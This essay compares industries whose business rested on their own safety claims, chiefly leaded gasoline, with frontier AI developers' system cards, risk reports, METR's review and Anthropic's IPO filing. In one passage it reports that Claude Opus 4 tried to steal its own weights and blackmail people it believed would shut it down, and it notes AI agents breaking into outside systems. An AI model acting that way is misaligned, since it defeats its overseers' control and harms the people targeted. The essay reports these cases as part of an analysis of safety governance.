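# Industries that depended on their own safety claims, as precedents for AI developers

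## How a business comes to depend on its own safety claims

A manufacturer usually knows more about the dangers of its product than the people who buy it, regulate it or live beside the factory, and those people often act on what the manufacturer tells them. In some industries the manufacturer depends on them too, because it can keep operating only while regulators, customers, courts or the public accept its statements about safety. Makers of leaded gasoline, cigarettes, nuclear reactors, prescription drugs and aircraft have all been in this position.

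These industries interest people who study frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, because AI risk management has relied mainly on companies governing themselves. Behrens and Özcan found this in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compared AI with nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation. An older industry can be instructive even if it doesn't closely resemble AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that a precedent can also teach what is unlikely to work.

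### The license to operate

A license to operate is whatever permission a business needs to continue. It takes three forms: a legal permit, acceptance by the people the business depends on, and protection from lawsuits large enough to ruin it.

The most familiar form of this dependence is the legal permit. In most countries a food business only has to register with the local authorities, but Behrens and Özcan note that some, such as companies that process animal products, must hold a license. A sausage maker that loses its license has to stop making sausages, whatever its customers think of them.

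A social license is the part of a business's permission to operate that the public, workers, customers and investors give informally and can withdraw. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, equates it with approval from affected people, local communities and other stakeholders. He cites a forestry company whose managers looked for a definition, found none, and settled on "meeting social expectations beyond the law". The strategy consultant Kevin Jenkins complains that there is still no agreed definition and that the meaning keeps changing as the phrase spreads to new fields. That is a fair criticism, and the term is useful only where one can name the people who might withdraw their approval and say what would happen to the business if they did.

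Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in *Social License and Environment Protection* (2002; final version in *Law & Social Inquiry*, 2004). They chose an industry where environmental spending is hard to justify because competition is intense, profits are unstable, and customers rarely pay more for cleaner pulp. Yet the nine mills whose discharges they could compare with legal limits released, on average, less than 40 percent of what their permits allowed on two common measures of water pollution. The researchers asked why in about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. Staff at one mill, which used to receive 300 to 350 complaints a year about its smell, said it had spent $13 million on odor control that no law required because "the driver is to pacify the community."

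Managers have reason to present their spending as good citizenship, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how much social pressure each mill faced. Some of the gap between discharges and permits was a margin against breakdowns that would otherwise have put a mill over its limit. But the odor control is hard to explain as part of that margin, since the mill was already far below its permit limit.

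Neighbors cannot formally enforce a social license, so they have to work through someone who can harm the business, such as a customer who cancels an order or a regulator who tightens a permit. In New Zealand, the Resource Management Act gave individuals the right to challenge changes to a mill's permit, which could delay a project for years. One mill faced 169 submissions, and managers there had a strong incentive to listen. A Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on a riverbank and ignored the complaints. Its managers were confident that the local group lacked the political or legal leverage, and the independent scientific evidence, to do them much damage.

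Businesses also depend on protection from ruinous lawsuits, which they get in different ways. A climbing gym with its permits in order and a waiting list of members will probably still close if no insurer will cover it, and the insurer's decision depends partly on what the gym reports about its ropes and staff. Larger companies may win in court, settle for sums they can afford, or benefit from a legislature that caps what they owe. Some companies are protected without having to do anything. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) treats liability and regulation as separate means of controlling accident risks and points to two weaknesses of liability: the people a company harms may never sue, and the company may be unable to pay in full if they do.

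Other writers divide the license differently. Gunningham and colleagues count legal, social and economic strands, and put customers, lenders and shareholders in the economic strand. Morrison (2014), in *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, counts political, legal and social strands. Liability should be a separate strand when the subject is safety claims, because a court can end a business that has valid permits and satisfied customers, and the dispute is often about what the company said about safety.

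### Load-bearing claims

A company's claim about the safety of its own product is load-bearing if withdrawing the claim would stop or seriously shrink the business. Companies could withdraw most of what they say about safety without much consequence.

The term "load-bearing" comes from Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book about finding the weak points in plans. A load-bearing assumption is one on which a plan's success most heavily depends. If the plan is a dinner for two, one such assumption is that the other person is free that evening. An earlier report of the same title, which the research institute RAND prepared for the US Army, gives a more mechanical definition, in which an assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organization's operations or plans (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993).

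To test whether a business depends on a safety claim, we can ask what would stop if the company withdrew the claim tomorrow, and who would stop it. Suppose a maker of gas heaters for living rooms says that its heaters do not release dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas without smell or color, into the room. It also says that their rounded corners make them safer around children than rival models. If the firm withdrew the claim about corners, it would lose some sales to parents. If it withdrew the claim about carbon monoxide, the regulator would order a recall, shops would stop selling the heaters, the insurer would cancel the policy, and owners would sue. Of the two claims, the business depends only on the one about carbon monoxide. Who would act matters as much as what would stop, because a business does not depend on a claim if withdrawing it would shock everyone but lead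 no one to act.

A load-bearing claim may be true, so Dewar separately asks how vulnerable each assumption is to future events. Plans for a first date and for a spouse's birthday both depend on the other person being available, but that assumption is far shakier for the first date. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable produce the worst surprises. Dewar warns that when a plan succeeds, people forget the assumptions that made it work, and that an assumption everyone in an organization accepts can become impossible to challenge.

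A company that does see the danger can respond in two ways, which Dewar calls shaping and hedging. Shaping means trying to make the assumption hold, and hedging means preparing for its failure. The heater firm hedges when it sets money aside for a recall. It shapes when it fits a better burner, but also when it hires a publicist to reassure customers about the old one. Both kinds of shaping help sustain the claim, but only the better burner makes anyone safer. A company that depends on a safety claim will therefore not necessarily put its effort into safety.

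### Four kinds of claim

Safety claims also differ in what they assert, and so in what would count against them. The heater firm might make any of these statements:

| Kind of claim | The heater firm's version | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "The product is safe" | "Our heater does not put dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide into a room." | Dangerous readings in rooms where people use the heater as intended |
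| "No harm has been proven" | "No study has shown that our heater made anyone ill." | A sound study that traces illness to the heater |
| "Our procedures catch problems" | "Our inspectors find every faulty burner before it leaves the factory." | A faulty burner in a customer's house, even if nobody fell ill |
| "We will solve the remaining problem in time" | "The seals last ten years, and we will have a replacement ready before then." | Ten years without a replacement, or work so far behind that none can be ready |

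"No harm has been proven" sounds like "the product is safe," but it can be true of a dangerous product. If nobody has studied a heater, no study has shown harm, and the heater may still be poisoning people. A firm can keep the statement true for years by not investigating. High carbon monoxide readings in living rooms would refute the claim of safety, but until someone found the sick owners and ruled out other causes, a careful spokesman could still say that no harm had been proven.

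A claim about procedures is more about the factory than the heater. One faulty burner in a customer's house refutes the absolute version in the table. To refute the softer version, "we catch nearly all of them", a critic needs to know how many got through, and usually only the firm has that count. A product can also be dangerous even when inspection is good, because inspectors compare each heater with the design and will pass every unit if the design itself is at fault.

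Promises about the future are the hardest to test, because there is seldom evidence that flatly contradicts them when a firm makes them. Outsiders can watch for what Dewar calls signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. A missed deadline for the first working seal would be one. A promise without dates has no such signposts, so people can go on believing it until the old seals start to leak.

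Many arguments about safety are confused because critics answer one kind of claim with evidence against another. A company can also retreat from one claim to a weaker one. If measurements disprove its claim that the product is safe, it can say that no harm has been proven, then point to its inspections, then promise a repair. It can keep selling at each stage as long as the people who control its license accept the weaker claim.

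### Burden of proof and the company's own evidence

Whether they accept it depends a good deal on who bears the burden of proof. Either the maker must show that the product is safe, or others must show that it is harmful. The choice matters most when nobody knows whether the product is safe. In that case, the first rule keeps the heater out of the shops, while the second lets it stay on sale. Under premarket approval, a strict form of the first rule, the maker may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety.

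In the four established industries that Behrens and Özcan examined, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must demonstrate that they stay within it. Food manufacturers, for instance, have to show that they follow the agency's rules, including limits on pesticide residues, and inspectors visit to check. In civil court, the burden of proof is normally on the plaintiff, so a person who sues over a heater has to show that it made them ill. Weak evidence about a product's safety may therefore hurt a company with its regulator but help it in court.

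In both places the company usually holds the best evidence. It designed and tested the product, employs the engineers who know where the design is weakest, and receives the complaints and returned units. It also decides which further tests to run and, unless a law compels disclosure, which results to publish. Putting the burden of proof on the company is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the regulator judges evidence that the company assembled.

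In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) shows that regulation alone fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little about the risk. Under liability, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to act on what it knows, even if it tells no one. But liability alone also fails in his model, because the company may escape suit or be unable to pay. He concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either.

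Companies do not always have this advantage. People who live near a pulp mill can smell it for themselves, which helps to explain why so much of the mills' voluntary spending went on odor. But activists could campaign against the mills over dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching pulp with chlorine, only after chemists had learned to detect it at low levels. Gunningham and colleagues add that the discovery would have attracted little notice if people had not already heard that dioxin was dangerous. For a disease that appears decades after exposure, a national health register may be more informative than any company's files. Governments can also make evidence public. The province of British Columbia published a scorecard of environmental performance and major infringements, and mill managers there found it effective because the public was less forgiving than the agencies.

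### Five questions

Five questions bring these points to bear on a particular company.

1. What did the company claim, and what rested on the claim? An answer needs the company's actual words, since so much turns on which of the four kinds of claim it made, and it should identify the people who could have stopped the business.

2. Who held the evidence? Results that the company kept to itself belong in the answer, and so do studies that nobody carried out.

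3. Who had to prove what? Regulators, courts and the public may each have applied a different rule, and the rule may have changed along the way.

4. How did people find the claim wanting? An accident, an outside scientist, a lawsuit that forced documents into the open and a missed deadline are all possible routes. They differ greatly in how much harm occurs before anyone finds out.

5. What did the company lose? It might be a permit, its customers, a great deal of money, or very little. If a company kept its business after its central claim collapsed, then either the claim had not been load-bearing after all, or the people with the power to act on its failure chose not to use it.

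## What AI developers claim about safety, and what rests on it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, tell the public about the safety of their products mostly in documents they design themselves. When they release a new model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Each company also has a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 it also began publishing periodic risk reports.

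AI developers' safety documents contain admissions that few manufacturers would publish. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions." The model had tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Anthropic released it anyway because it judged that none of this amounted to a major new risk. Since the company does not claim that the model behaves well, its business depends on other people accepting that judgment.

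### What the developers assert

Anthropic comes closest to saying "the product is safe" when it rates the risk of a catastrophe as low. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misalignment at length, where an AI system pursues something its developers and users don't intend. The company argues in numbered steps that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities," that it expects the misalignment it knows about to do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have overlooked severe, pervasive misalignment. If it is wrong about that last point, it argues, its safeguards are still "somewhat likely" to limit the damage. This type of argument is called a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

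No instrument can settle a dispute about the risk of an AI catastrophe the way a carbon monoxide meter can settle one about a heater. The catastrophe has not happened, and Anthropic bases words such as "unlikely" on its own interpretation of its tests. To its credit, the company lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. It also changes its ratings. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

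A developer that reports that its tests have not shown a dangerous capability is making the AI version of the claim that "no harm has been proven." Anthropic went further in May 2025 and announced that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard," as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. ASL-4 is the fourth of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a series of increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Ruling something out requires a test on which a dangerous model would score differently from a harmless one. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by that month, meaning that models scored so well that the tests no longer distinguished a capable model from a more capable one. Like a heater firm that has never studied its heaters, a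 developer with saturated tests can truthfully say that no test has revealed a problem, whether or not one exists.

A safety framework is a developer's claim that it will follow certain procedures, testing each model for dangerous capabilities and holding back any model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards. These procedures sometimes have visible results. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on cyberattack tasks was "strong enough that it has passed our early warning alert threshold." Newman and colleagues took this as a sign that developers must learn to refuse releases.

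Safety procedures sometimes fail. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but The Next Web reported that until April 2026 the classifiers were off for 133 million chats with contractors. The failure is comparable to a faulty burner in a customer's house, and it counts against Anthropic's procedures whether or not any contractor misused a chat. But the public knows about it only because Anthropic disclosed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected the company to admit to all of them.

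Promises to solve a problem in time are often tied to an event rather than a date. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3." In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and Obsolete found that the company's policy at the time did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After Obsolete published this, the company added, correctly, that it does define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. But in 2023 it had also promised detailed tests for warning signs, and those were still missing.

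OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward building an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, so OpenAI is counting on a future product to help make its future products safe. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). That promise has no date, and OpenAI itself will judge when the condition is met.

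### Has AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's claim about using AI to develop AI has had closer outside examination than most. If a model takes over much of the coding and experimenting, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more, which leaves people less time to check each one. Researchers call the full version of this process recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. Anthropic sets the threshold, measures its own distance from it and can revise it, as it did between its February and August reports.

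The outside examiner was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from automated research, and then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. In August Anthropic again rated that risk "low," but with less confidence, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

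In the public version of the August report, Anthropic also wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The company was less definite in the private version, which METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

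In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR doubted Anthropic's claim about where those models stood relative to the company's own early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. Both judgments can be right, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

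The review came out of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and records of code, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic combines its models' test scores into its own version of an index that the research group Epoch AI publishes. From October 2025, Anthropic's index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true speedup could be below or above two.

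The share of the acceleration due to AI also matters. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone has multiplied the pace by roughly 1.7. That is below the threshold, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be above it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

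The staff's impressions are much less useful. Employees with access to the best internal model reported that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company as a whole was moving about twice as fast. Either people overrate the help they get or most of the extra work does not go into better models. METR found these reports hard to interpret and was right not to base its estimate on them.

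### Who could redact what

METR has reviewed Anthropic's August report under two different sets of terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any part of their review or blocked its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented and kept all their conclusions.

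For the November study, Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its records, though it withheld a few items as too sensitive. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it could freely state its overall conclusions about risk. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

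Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, gave a fuller defense in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were "commercially sensitive" and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He argued that this would worsen the risks that worry METR. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

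Both of his reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell which one decided a given cut, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would redact much the same pages as one that wanted only to prevent a race. METR's involvement is still a gain. Its researchers had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and they published a less flattering conclusion than Anthropic's. KSL quotes their finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." But the public must still take the evidence itself on trust, now from two organizations instead of one.

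Anthropic's August claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" mattered within the company's own policy, but its business did not depend on it. If Anthropic had written "roughly two" instead, it would have been harder to maintain that the security and monitoring measures in its plan were not yet due. No customer or regulator had tied a decision to the number. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR publicly cast doubt on the number, and it completed the sale later that month.

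### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. A company has more reason to disclose risks in such a filing than in its advertising, because investors can sue over risks it failed to disclose. Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risk. SpaceX, a rival in AI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own filing to risk.

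The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The filing is more useful for showing how Anthropic thinks it could be harmed. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. This could lead to safety incidents, intervention by regulators and harm to its reputation, any of which could hurt the business. Anthropic also expects to suffer if another company's model causes harm, because "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

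Anthropic's ability to keep operating therefore depends partly on its rivals' conduct. A firm that makes safe heaters has a similar problem if a competitor's heater kills a family and the government bans the whole category. Such a firm has a reason to want strict rules for everyone, and also a reason to reassure the public about products it did not make.

Anthropic also said in the filing that people could sue it over harm from its models and that it might not find adequate insurance. A catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." A climbing gym without adequate insurance would close, but Anthropic can keep operating because it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures from the filing that Mowshowitz quotes. That would pay for many lawsuits, but not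 for a disaster too large for the insurance industry to cover.

Anthropic has committed to spend more than it holds in reserve. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. A large part of its revenue depends on a small number of customers and sales channels. If one big customer left after an accident, Anthropic would still owe most of the money for cloud computing, so a loss of trust that another software company might survive could seriously damage it.

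Anthropic also told investors about the opposite danger. Its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and on Mowshowitz's reading, it says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to pay for a race toward more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The business therefore needs people to believe its models are safe, but it also needs to build new ones quickly, which makes that belief harder to justify.

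### Who can stop a developer today

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires premarket approval for these companies' models, so anyone who wants to stop a model must usually act after it is on sale.

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer's safety case matters a great deal when the Commission uses these powers, because the Commission will start with the company's own account of the risks and look for weaknesses in it.

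Regulatory powers are more scattered in the United States. Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. An audit can give outsiders new evidence, but someone other than the auditor has to act on it. The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, has opened an industry-wide probe that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In a deception case, the safety claim itself is the possible offense, so a company can get into trouble for overstating safety as well as for building something dangerous.

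In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would lose some goodwill in Washington, though the value of that goodwill may vary widely from year to year.

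The federal government can also use export controls, which are based on national security and do not require it to prove in advance that a product has harmed anyone. In June 2026, US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two of its models. A carefully argued system card is of little use to a developer facing such restrictions unless officials choose to read it.

### Does the business really depend on these claims?

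Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, which is some evidence that its business depends on that claim. Boston 25 News suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is the company's main selling point. Customers who chose Anthropic because of its commitment to safety would have a reason to leave if they stopped believing in it.

Anthropic's safety claims also matter for keeping staff. The founders told investors that they had started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers," and people who joined for that purpose could resign over a broken promise. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, and it lists the loss of key staff as a risk. A few hundred resignations in critical teams could slow it more than a fine would. But nobody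 has shown how many people would leave, and well-paid employees have reasons to stay.

AI developers may depend less on being judged safe than their own language suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion. The institute is not neutral, and investors may disagree with its grades, but poor safety grades clearly do not stop developers from raising money.

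Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it weakened a safety pledge. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause would have hurt the company most when a rival was close behind, which is exactly when the new policy no longer requires one. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, even though there had already been several incidents that year in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

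The day before Anthropic's record IPO, a large group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," it said. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a few people who run AI companies. Some of the signatories rarely agree about AI, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for wanting it to speed up.

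Anthropic tells its critics that stopping alone would achieve little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 asking AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The company has committed to admitting outside evaluators, and McCandlish presented METR's study as an example of what they can do. But Anthropic holds that the slowdown itself must apply across the industry, as Mowshowitz found in the filing. This is a serious reply, because a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses its influence over them. It would be more persuasive if Anthropic had named the conditions under which it would slow down even if its rivals did not. According to METR's figures, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while Amodei was asking for a slower pace.

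The share sale is weaker evidence about Anthropic's dependence on its safety claims than it seems. Anthropic had weakened a promise and misjudged, or at least understated, its position on a scale it had created, but it had not withdrawn its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. If it withdrew that claim and kept selling the models, the European Commission could hardly ignore the announcement, large customers would have to explain to their own boards why they were still buying, and some employees would leave. The company probably does depend on that claim, which is the one METR agreed with after reading material unavailable to the public.

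## Leaded gasoline, 1923 to 1996

For most of the twentieth century, oil companies added tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to gasoline to make engines run better. Cars blew the lead into the air as fine dust. Physicians had long known that lead was poisonous, so the companies needed officials and drivers to believe that the lead in gasoline would do no harm. The United States did not ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996.

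### An additive against engine knock

A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, compresses them with a piston and lights them with a spark. Greater compression gets more work out of each gallon, but with the gasoline of the 1920s it also caused "knock", violent burning that could damage the engine. In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, explained how his staff looked for a cure. They tried iodine, then aniline, then compounds of selenium and tellurium. Tetraethyl lead was 40 or 50 times as effective as anything before it, and one part in about 1,300 parts of gasoline was enough. At first it left lead oxide on the spark plugs, so the researchers added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the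 street.

General Motors had alternatives to lead. Kettering acknowledged that fuels containing alcohol or benzol, a coal product that is mostly benzene, also prevented knocking at high compression. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik (1994) argues that the company chose lead over viable alternatives. But Kettering's standard benzol blend was 40 percent benzol, while a gallon of gasoline needed less than a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead. Benzol was also poisonous. By one oil company's figures, benzol blends made up 70 percent of the gasoline that Baltimore used in 1923, but the city's health department had not investigated whether they harmed anyone.

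Leaded gasoline went on sale on February 1, 1923. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive under a brand name that left out the word "lead". The chemical company DuPont manufactured most of the additive.

### Deaths at the plants

A chemist warned the Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had discovered the additive's effect, replied. According to Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), Midgley admitted that "no actual experimental data has been taken" but still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

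General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. It chose a government laboratory because it knew the public would distrust a company study, but it wanted control over what the laboratory published. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl also asked for the right to approve them, and the Bureau agreed.

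In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely ill out of 49 workers. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports seven deaths there, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. Newspapers called the additive "looney gas". New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded gasoline, and New York's ban lasted more than three years.

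The day after the fifth Bayway victim died, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that exhaust from leaded gasoline did not endanger the public. The timing did not help the Bureau's credibility, but Ethyl was reasonable to distinguish the danger to plant workers from the danger to the public. The dead men had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, which attacks the brain within days. Drivers and pedestrians would mostly be exposed to small amounts of ordinary lead dust, and the plant deaths could not show what twenty years of that exposure would do.

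Midgley blamed the workers for carelessness. He washed his hands in the liquid to show reporters that it was safe to touch, although he had taken a long vacation in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline when it suspended sales on May 5, 1925.

### The conference of May 1925

Two weeks later Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought company officials, physicians, health officers and labor representatives together in Washington. He told them that no federal law let his agency stop sales of leaded gasoline, even if it proved harmful. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson observed that the government would have had the power if gasoline were a food. States and cities could still ban leaded gasoline, so Ethyl's ability to sell it depended on what their health officers concluded.

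Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further, when the President had appointed a committee to find ways to conserve oil. He said that some animals had died in experiments and some had not, and that the company could not abandon such a discovery because of fears without proof. Ethyl had by now moved from Midgley's assurance that the additive was safe to the weaker claim that nobody had proven it harmful.

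Henderson tried to estimate the harm in advance, using the amount of carbon monoxide in New York's air and the amount of lead a car would emit with it. He calculated that if all the lead left the exhaust, a person on a busy street would inhale half a milligram in ten hours, and a garage worker about two and a half milligrams. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. He acknowledged that some of the lead would stick in the muffler, so his figures were too high for cars of the time.

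In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson also predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government recognized the danger.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, doubted that any precautions would work outside a factory. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She urged the chemists to find a substitute, pointing out that the British had done so during the war. In 1916 the British were coating their fighter planes with a varnish that poisoned the workers who applied it. After 12 deaths they found a replacement, even though they badly needed the planes.

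Other speakers disagreed about whether leaded gasoline had to be proved safe or proved harmful. Joseph Aub, a Harvard physician, thought cars might soon scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year across the country, and that someone must first prove it was not poisonous. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, said officials should not act until the laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive and agreed with each other. Yet Emerson also helped write a resolution calling for sales to stop while a committee investigated. Howard objected "most strenuously". The conference settled on a version that asked for the committee but only praised Ethyl's decision to suspend sales, leaving the company free to resume them.

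### What a study of 252 men could detect

Cumming appointed seven experts and asked them to report by January 1926, which left about seven months to organize a study, carry it out and write it up. Rosner and Markowitz describe the groups that the committee's investigators examined:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Chauffeurs whose cars used leaded gasoline | 77 |
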